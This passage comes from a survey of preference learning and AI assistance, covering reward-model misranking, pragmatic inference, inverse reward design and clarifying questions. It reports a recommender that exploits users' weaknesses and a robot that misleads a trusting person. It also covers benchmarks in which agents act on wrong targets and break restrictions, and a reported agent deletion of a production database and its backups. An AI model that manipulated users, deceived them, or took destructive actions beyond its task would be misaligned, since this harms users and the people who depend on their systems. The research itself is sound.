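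Xing gives every comparison its own attention multiplier β and a default η, which covers habits such as preferring the longer answer. The log-odds of choosing one answer over the other are then η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference the rater would see after thinking it through. Suppose answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and many raters compare each pair:

| Comparison | True difference | Raters who choose the better answer |
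|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But a standard reward model fitted to these votes, with one β for all pairs, scores A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0, which wrongly ranks B above A. B scores high because its merits over C are easy to see, while A's are hard to see, and the fit has to put all three answers on one scale. More votes of the same kind only make the wrong ranking more certain.

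A better fitting method wouldn't solve this either, because Xing proves that votes alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. This is a smaller version of the problem of separating planners from reward functions. Even if the attention multiplier β is known, low attention makes labels nearly uninformative. When one answer is better than another by 1 point, identifying it with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 votes if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1.

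Xing tested whether votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers, fit a single scale. The filtered data held about 15,000 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes was cyclic, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. This shows that no single score per model explains the votes completely, but the misfit is small and weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Different people asking different questions could also cause it, even if every voter paid attention.

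Response times may show how much better one option is than another. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar was better but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Their average response time, however, fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The reanalysis did not test whether this holds for long written answers, but companies that collect ratings could easily record response times.

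Lowering β makes the training process learn less from a doubtful comparison. It doesn't supply the verdict a more careful rater would have given, and that is the verdict that matters for the medical answers.

### People who are still learning what they like

All these models treat a person's errors as fixed, but people improve. One of the simulated pilots in Hong and colleagues' lander experiments was still learning to fly, and the assistant's error grew with the distance between that pilot and a trained one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies the general case of a person who is still learning, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers.

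An assistant that assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks can't learn much beyond their favourite. Someone who watches nothing but thrillers may dislike every other kind of film or like them all equally, so the assistant wouldn't know what to recommend when no thriller is available. It could recommend whatever the person chose last. The paper proves that this loses hardly more in total than the person does while learning, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the assistant will do better than the person.

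If the person makes noisily rational choices while still learning their own tastes, the assistant can learn more by counting those choices. Suppose they settle on 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries, with β = 1. The gap in value between thrillers and documentaries is then the natural logarithm of 70/10, or 1.95. Early experiments distort the count, but the distortion shrinks as the person watches more films. If the first 30 films were split evenly among the three kinds and the rest followed the settled proportions, the estimated gap would be 1.24 after 100 films and 1.86 after 1,000. The guarantees are weakest for options the person rarely chooses, because a few choices more or less then change the estimate a lot. The assistant also needs to know β to set the size of the gaps.

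The person still has to learn at a known pace and stop changing. Neither model fits someone whose taste in films develops because of what the assistant recommends.

### Using the model against the person

As De Peuter and Kaski warned, an assistant can use a model of someone's biases against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated this with a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that concern what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five that concern tricks to keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The better a video fits the user's tastes and weaknesses, the more likely they are to finish it. But they benefit only from the fit with their tastes, and a video that fits their tastes poorly leaves them worse off than if they had done something else.

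A system given information about users' tastes and weaknesses, and designed only to get them to finish videos, succeeded 77% of the time but left them about 2.4 points worse off. A system that picked the video each user would enjoy most got them to the end only 46% of the time but left them about 3 points better off.

Gorman and Armstrong also ran systems that were designed to get people to finish videos but started with less information. The system given only people's weaknesses did the most harm at first. The one given only their tastes did the least, but its harm grew as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. So withholding a model of human error from such a system only delays the problem.

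Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and work back to their values. This conflicts with Chan and colleagues' advice to model biases carefully. In the simulation, the harm arose because the system aimed for finished videos. An assistant that received the principal's own reward would have no reason to exploit a weakness, and could use its knowledge of that weakness to present a good video in a way that gets watched. Gorman and Armstrong would reply that designers refine the aim by trial and error, and until they get it right, the system has a detailed model of people's weaknesses and an aim that is partly wrong.

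A robot can exploit a person without anyone intending it. In an example from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. Carrying is slightly easier for the robot, and if the person knew this, the robot would bring all four plates. But the person doesn't know it and trusts that the robot isn't acting to influence them. So the robot brings only one plate, and the person infers that carrying must be hard for it and brings two more.

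| | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows how hard carrying is for the robot | 2.4 | 4 |
| The person trusts the robot | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot misled the person because it planned well for its own reward, with a correct model of how a trusting person draws conclusions. Nobody programmed it to mislead. A more suspicious person does better only with some prior knowledge. If they are already fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, a single plate doesn't convince them otherwise, and the robot has to bring all four. A trusting person with the same prior knowledge still ends up carrying two. Losey and Sadigh see a good use for the effect in assistive robots whose users rely on them too much, since a robot that seems to need help may get its user to do more.

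## Instructions as deliberate signals

In Losey and Sadigh's table-setting example, the robot decided how many plates to carry by considering what the person would conclude from its choice. People also consider what an assistant will conclude from their instructions, usually with better intentions than the robot's. Someone who walks to the coffee machine is only getting coffee, but someone who orders a coffee chooses words so that the assistant will understand. The principal in Milli and colleagues' game of repeated orders never chooses orders with the assistant's understanding in mind.

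### Doing and showing

*Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, uses the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner works quickly, but one teaching a beginner might wash their hands slowly and in full view after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner sees it matters. A teacher can choose examples with the same purpose. The numbers 2, 2, 2 and the numbers 2, 18, 202 are all even, but only the second set would teach the idea of even numbers to someone who had never heard of it.

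In one experiment, 58 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took points away. Half of them earned points only for their own route. The other half also earned the points scored by a second person, who would watch their route and then cross a different grid. The first group took short routes. The second group walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth between two safe colours. An ordinary reward-inference program learned the tile values better from the second group's routes, although it was designed for routes that weren't meant to teach.

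*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of people and two kinds of assistants. A *literal* person does or says what is best for the task, without thinking about who is watching. A *pedagogic* person chooses the act that will inform the assistant. A *literal assistant* interprets every act as if it came from a literal person, and a *pragmatic assistant* as if it came from a pedagogic one. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it refers to meaning that depends on context. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

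Suppose a person shows an assistant how to cross a park. The assistant knows that the path is allowed and thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or not. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks either route at random, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the path. When the person takes the path, a literal assistant, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, because such a person is half as likely to take the path if grass is allowed. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to 0.

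### An assistant that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, arrange these players in a chain, each modelling the one before:

- A literal person acts as if alone.
- A literal assistant assumes that it is watching such a person.
- A pedagogic person predicts how a literal assistant would react to each possible act, and chooses accordingly.
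- A pragmatic assistant assumes that it is watching a pedagogic person.

In their example, a person and an assistant take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes. After each has placed one block, the two blocks are stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one more on top and one at the side, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person moves next and the assistant places the last block.

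Let *b* be the assistant's belief that the person wants the wide shape, and suppose the person puts a block at the side. A literal person who wants the wide shape always does this. One who wants the tall shape does it half the time, because either block could come first. A literal assistant's belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

$$\frac{b\times 1}{b\times 1+(1-b)\times\frac{1}{2}}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

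This is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes a person who never errs, and allowing for errors would make the block weaker evidence. The assistant puts the last block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above one half. This requires *b* to be above one third, the value at which 2*b*/(1 + *b*) equals one half.

If *b* starts at 0.2, the side block raises it to only 0.33, so the assistant puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. The person could put a block on top instead, but a literal person who wanted the wide shape would never do that, so the assistant becomes certain of the tall shape and finishes it with a side block. Either way the person gets the wrong shape, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant *incorrigible* in the short term.

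### How pragmatic reading removes the ceiling

A pedagogic person starts by predicting the literal assistant's reactions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that this person expects the literal assistant to slip sometimes, following the noisy-rationality formula. With *b* = 0.2 and β = 1 for the assistant, the predictions are:

| The person's block | Chance that the literal assistant then plays at the side | Expected points if the person wants the wide shape | Expected points if the person wants the tall shape |
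|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should play at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should now play on top. A pragmatic assistant that assumes the person is pedagogic and perfectly reliable therefore treats a side block as proof of the wide shape, even if it had thought that shape very unlikely.

Starting from *b* = 0.2, the person's move carries a signal only because the assistant is expected to slip sometimes. A literal assistant that never slipped would build the tall shape after either move, so the person would have no reason to prefer one move to the other.

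The method requires that each goal have best moves it shares with no other goal, and that signalling not reduce the reward. The blocks meet both conditions, because someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting with the top block. The cook who washes their hands slowly doesn't meet the second, because the lesson delays dinner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that when both conditions hold, the pair does as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the start, and further rounds of modelling each other don't improve the result.

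The assistant also needs the person to be reliable. If the person's moves follow the formula with β = 2, a side block raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape from 20% to only 42%, so it still builds the tall one. With β = 5, a person who wants the tall shape remembers to play on top 90% of the time, and the belief rises to 71%. With β = 10, it rises to 95%.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, found a similar dependence in a simulated kitchen. In one scene the assistant wrongly believes that the person is making salad. The person, who wants soup, waits for a turn. A pragmatic assistant learns from this that salad is unlikely, since someone making salad would have added the spinach. A literal assistant misses the hint. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

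| Reliability of the person | Literal assistant, person acts as if alone | Pragmatic assistant, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

The simulated person teaches without being programmed to, because a better-informed assistant cooks better. Malik and colleagues saw the same in larger cooking games. The gain from teaching is small for the least reliable people, who need the help most.

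### When the person is not teaching

Suppose the person in the block example wants the tall shape and, without thinking about the assistant, starts at the side. The pragmatic assistant builds the wide shape. With *b* = 0.2, and if that belief is accurate and nobody slips, each pairing builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 20% | 20% |
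| Pragmatic assistant | 40% | 0% |

Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where both players receive the same reward, the four pairings of person and assistant always rank in the same order, up to ties. A pedagogic person with a pragmatic assistant comes first, because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. A pedagogic person with a literal assistant comes second, because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. A literal person with a literal assistant comes third, and a literal person with a pragmatic assistant comes last, because the literal assistant is the best partner for a literal person. The order holds even if the pedagogic person teaches badly, as long as their teaching is no worse than none.

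The right choice therefore depends on how many people teach. In the block example, the pragmatic assistant makes fewer mistakes if more than half of them do. If the assistant starts out 95% sure of the tall shape, and that confidence is justified, about 89% of people must teach for the pragmatic assistant to do better. With fewer teachers, it would too often abandon a good guess because of a carelessly chosen block.

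Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the routes that Ho and colleagues had recorded. As the theory predicts, the worst pairing was the pragmatic assistant with people who were only earning points. But the literal assistant was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be chance. The pragmatic assistant had done better in simulations with ideal teachers.

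Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways nobody has described.

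In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of robots learning to clean a room and to push a medicine box, and asked how they would help. Some would have praised or corrected the robot, some would have demonstrated the task, and others would have given it a map. Some would have deliberately done nothing so that the robot could learn by itself. An assistant that treated this silence as a hint would misread it.

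As in Shah and colleagues' experiments, a model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily help an assistant infer what they want. When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a mixture of the two models, it predicted the routes much better, but its guesses about the rewards didn't improve. They also constructed a small example in which the better predictor is worse at inference. In a version with drinks, three guests want tea and six want coffee, and a third of each group orders only "a hot drink". An assistant that knows this but thinks tea and coffee equally popular can learn nothing from the vague order. Another assistant also thinks them equally popular, but wrongly believes that coffee drinkers are vague two thirds of the time, so it takes the vague order as two-to-one evidence for coffee. Its two mistakes cancel out and it gets the right odds, since two of the three vague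 guests want coffee.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control. This holds in the block example. The literal assistant fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can't prevent it. The pragmatic assistant fails more people if nobody teaches it, but any of them could have had the tall shape by starting with the top block. This helps people who work out the rule, but someone who gets the wrong shape once may not know why. The 2026 paper also tested only simulated people, so Milli and Dragan's result is still the best evidence about real ones. They suggest building assistants that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

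### Telling one speaker from another

An assistant could also learn which people to interpret pragmatically. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this with three language models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). The models built block structures from the instructions of two simulated speakers, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the structure just built when Pragmatic Pia left it out, but only four times in twelve when Literal Lisa did. The models saw the right answer after each attempt.

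A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question lost 5. Asking and then building correctly earns 5 points. Guessing earns 10 on average with Pia and loses about 3 with Lisa, so the best policy is to always ask Lisa and never ask Pia. In a separate test, the models reported less confidence after Lisa's vague instructions than after Pia's, so their confidence reflected the difference. But when they had to act, they either asked both speakers too often or kept guessing.

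Models also have trouble as speakers. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a model that could see the whole plan and built a structure alone ended with over 90% of the blocks in place. When three other models gave it instructions, the figure was 40% to 46%, although all of them could see the whole plan.

People's actions can supply information that their instructions leave out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes a program that interprets each instruction together with what the person is doing. The program identified people's goals much more accurately than a language model that took the instructions literally.

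### What the author of an objective had in mind

A written objective is also something a person says to an assistant, and that person may have overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot called Rob. She expects Rob to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When Rob encounters lava, which Alice never considered, her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight in.

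*Inverse reward design* treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice probably wrote something that works well where she expected Rob to be:

$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w)\;\propto\;e^{\beta\,V(\tilde{w},\,w)}$$

Here *w* is the true reward function and *w̃* is the written one. *V* is how well a robot following *w̃* would do, judged by *w*, in the setting Alice had in mind. This is the noisy-rationality formula with reward functions as the options, and β measures how good Alice is at writing them. Her setting contained no lava, so a true reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well. So Rob learns a lot about grass from what she wrote, but nothing about lava.

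That uncertainty alone doesn't make Rob careful. Suppose the route through the lava takes 4 steps and the route around it takes 8, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made Rob choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −24 through the lava and −8 around it, so Rob goes around.

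In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It still avoided lava in a harder version where it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. All the robots did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because a lava square could then be labeled as the target.

The same caution would also make Rob avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should ask its designer in such cases. They also model Alice's errors as random slips, so a designer who always underrates the same danger would mislead Rob even in familiar places.

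Standing instructions have the same problem. A traveller who writes "always book the cheapest flight" while looking at a list of direct flights hasn't said anything about twenty-hour stopovers. If the list had been full of flights with long stopovers, the same instruction would suggest that the traveller can tolerate them. An assistant's conclusions from an omission should therefore depend on what the person was looking at, which the instruction rarely records.

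### Conventions that outsiders cannot read

Two players can share a code that works perfectly between them but fails with anyone else. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue and a red button who wants an assistant to fetch a blue or a red object. The obvious code is to press the blue button for the blue object, but pressing it for the red object works just as well if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious code, which game theorists call a *focal point*.

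*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much such codes add in the card game Hanabi. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they have to play cards in the right order. They may give hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in the partner's hand. From the hints and the visible cards, one can calculate exactly how likely a played card is to fail if the hints mean only what they literally say. The *convention gap* is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If partners' choices of hint revealed nothing beyond their literal content, the gap would shrink to zero over many games.

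| Who plays the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with the AI player Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with the AI player Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with the AI player Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based AI players with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Full and Intentional choose hints based on what they want the person to do next, while Outer gives hints that are literally informative. People failed far more often with Outer, even though its hints ruled out more possibilities across their whole hand. The difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people with different partners. The last row is near zero mainly because those AI players seldom played a card that could fail.

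Full also interpreted people's hints as signals to play or discard. Going by the hints' literal meaning, the cards it played had a 32% chance of failing, but 15% failed. Intentional and Outer, which waited for cards they knew to be safe, almost never played a card that failed.

People can also see signals that aren't there. When they played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22% of the time with human partners, compared with a literal prediction of 69%. With AI partners they failed 84% of the time, compared with a prediction of 72%. They may have carried over habits from playing with people, but the data can't show why they chose those cards. The games between people came from a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

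Fukushima and colleagues also analysed AI players trained in levels that resemble Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's chain. A level 1 player treats its partner's past moves as random and infers little from them beyond their literal content. A player at each higher level assumes its partner plays one level below it. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, as the players took more risks and failed less. However, each player in these games was paired with a copy of itself, so the results may not carry over to human partners.

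### Learning a code together

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used their simplified assistance game to study how a person and an assistant can develop a shared code when they start without one. The person's preference may change from round to round, and after each response the assistant learns only how much reward the pair received. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with 63% of the best fixed pair's total, which is the limit for fast methods.

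They found methods for both players that make the average shortfall per round shrink towards zero. The person works out which pair of policies would have suited the preferences so far, follows their half of it, and rarely changes policy. The assistant keeps a separate record for each thing the person can do, and learns which response has worked best after it lately. If the person changed policy often, the assistant would be learning to respond to one they had already dropped.

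A person and an assistant learn faster together if they agree beforehand on a list that translates sequences of the person's acts into policies for the assistant. The person can then use those acts to signal a new policy, which the assistant adopts without trial and error. Ignoring small corrections, increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 10,000 divides the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall by about 10 with such a list and by about 3 without one. Whether a pair without a list can match the faster rate is an open question.

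The method requires the assistant to know only its options and the reward it received, but the person has to know what every combination of acts would have been worth and compute a good plan from that, which hardly anyone would do. The guarantee also requires that the person's preferences don't change in response to what the assistant does. And a real assistant often doesn't learn the reward. For example, a traveller who dislikes a hotel may stay the night and say nothing, and the assistant may then book it again.

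## Incomplete instructions: asking, guessing or stopping

An assistant that keeps booking a hotel its traveller silently dislikes could have asked first. Questions help most when the instruction left something out. An *underspecified instruction* lacks information the assistant needs to do what the principal wants. "Delete the old report" is underspecified if the folder holds two old reports. A *mistaken instruction* may be complete but name the wrong thing, as when someone writes "delete the May report" but means the March one.

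When two files fit "the old report", the assistant can notice the ambiguity and ask which one the person means. But if only one file fits "the May report", it has no reason to ask, even if the person named the wrong file, unless it knows something else, such as that the person is presenting that report tomorrow. Some omissions are just as hard to notice, as when someone asks for a customer list and forgets to mention that the billing records are confidential. The order looks complete.

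### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant with an underspecified instruction can guess, ask or stop. Decision theorists compare these options by the *value of information*, an idea that Ronald Howard set out in 1966. The assistant estimates how well it would do on average if it chose after hearing the answer, and subtracts how well it would do by choosing now. It should ask if the difference exceeds the cost of the question, *c*:

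$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid y]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a)]\;>\;c$$

Here *y* is the person's answer and *a* is any action the assistant could take, including doing nothing. A question has no value if no possible answer would change what the assistant does.

Suppose the assistant is told to delete "the old report" and is 70% sure that this means the January file rather than the February one. Deleting the right file scores +10. Deleting the wrong one scores −100, because there is no backup. Asking a question subtracts 1, and when asked, the person names the right file 90% of the time.

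| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the January file | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 | −23 |
| Stops | | 0 |
| Asks, then deletes the file the person names | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 | −2 |
| Asks, then deletes only if the answer is January | 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 − 1 | +2.3 |
| Asks twice, then deletes only if both answers agree | 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 2 | +5.1 |

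With these stakes, deleting a file is worthwhile only if the assistant is more than 91% sure it is the right one. If the person says "January", the assistant's confidence in January rises from 70% to 95%, which is enough. If the person says "February", its confidence in February rises from 30% to only 79%, so it should leave both files alone.

The value of a question therefore depends on how often the person answering it is right. If they are right more than half the time but less than 84% of the time, a single question isn't worth asking and the assistant should stop. Between 84% and 96%, it should ask and delete only if the answer matches its guess. Above 96%, it should ask and do as the person says.

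Asking twice comes out best in the table only because the calculation treats the two answers as independent. That is reasonable if the person sometimes clicks the wrong name. Someone who has confused the two files will give the same wrong answer again, and the second question then wastes 1. Showing them the first lines of the file would help more.

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests (cited in Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). Most of those approvals may be correct. But if the habit of pressing "yes" lowers someone's reliability from 90% to 80%, the question about the report is no longer worth asking.

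### Missing goals and missing restrictions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents get incomplete instructions. It used one complete and six incomplete versions of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, attempted every version in four harnesses, the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its actions.

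Across 20,160 runs, Huang and colleagues checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete instructions. No one answered the agent's questions during the runs. To estimate how much replies would have helped, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete instructions.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had got full answers |
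|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual, but every finished run broke a restriction. This is partly because the scoring held agents to restrictions nobody had told them about, but it also shows how hard it is to notice missing constraints. Judging by the estimated gain of 3.2 points, agents asked a question in only about one in twenty runs with missing constraints, compared with roughly a third of runs with a missing goal.

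Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best on the complete instructions but worst on the incomplete ones, where they averaged 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the incomplete ones, at 24.8%.

### Acting on the wrong thing

Guessing does more damage when the agent controls live systems. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working in a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Their benchmark has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

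Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The environment and the correct action stay the same. No human approves the agent's actions during a run. A script compares the system before and after each run and flags two kinds of error, which can occur together. A *wrong-target* act changes something other than the intended object, and an *over-scope* act does more than the task requires, for instance by using too broad a command.

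| Harness and model | Did the right thing only | Wrong target | Over scope | Either error | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
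| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Between 27% and 46% of all runs contained an error, as did 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted. The paper's abstract presents the higher range as a share of all runs. DeepSeek V4 did the right thing most often and also made the most errors, because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked.

Agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the object exactly, 68% of their actions were correct and within scope, compared with 9% when the description was at its vaguest and fitted several objects. An agent that knows which branch the user means can often work out what a vague verb means, but it can't use good sense to work out which of three old branches the user meant.

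Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would damage a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would stay contained (65.5%). In the example of the two reports, reducing the loss from a wrong deletion from 100 to 10 raises the value of guessing from −23 to +4, so an assistant that weighed consequences would act much more readily in the safer case. The benchmark compares only two levels of danger and conveys them only through wording, but in all five combinations agents acted nearly as often at one level as at the other.

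Agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues think this is because a missing target suggests a question the user can answer, such as which of the listed branches to delete, whereas a dangerous setting signals risk without pointing to a missing fact. The same explanation would fit the agents in AM-Bench that seldom asked about restrictions nobody had mentioned.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference. In AM-Bench, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to get a model to ask more often without retraining it.

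### When to ask during a long task

An agent writing a quarterly report might spend 30 steps on a table before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, use this example to explain why the user's answer to a question loses value as work proceeds. In their model, if *C(t)* is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing information, the answer is worth at most 1 − *C(t)* times its value at the start. This assumes the agent can't undo its steps, which fits sending an email better than drafting a table.

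The researchers measured the effect on 84 underspecified tasks. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information; the researchers supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected steps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks that required outside tools.

| When the agent learned the missing information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
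|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task. Information about data sources lost value more gradually, probably because agents can find some sources by looking around. But the goal figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model, and the other two sets of tasks gave different results. In code repair, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This contradicts the paper's general claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On simulated office tasks, agents failed so often that the timing made no clear difference.

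Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions at any time, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude both asked too late to make up for a missing goal. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to their questions. The models in AM-Bench are newer, but they still asked in only about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions.

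### Rewarding useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small language model to ask better questions, using two rewards that they call CIGAsk. In one example, a user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct 2019 figure.

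One reward measures how useful the user's reply to the model's question was. A copy of the model that training doesn't change estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the reply in the conversation. The reward grows with the difference, so a question gets almost no reward if the user only repeats the request. The other reward is for knowing when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets 0 for answering one directly.

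The researchers tested the rewards on questions about financial tables and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

| Rewards used besides the answer score | Average answer score | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Useful replies only | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| When to ask only | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
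| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The model did improve, but it still asks many unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, roughly three in five of the model's questions were about requests that were already clear.

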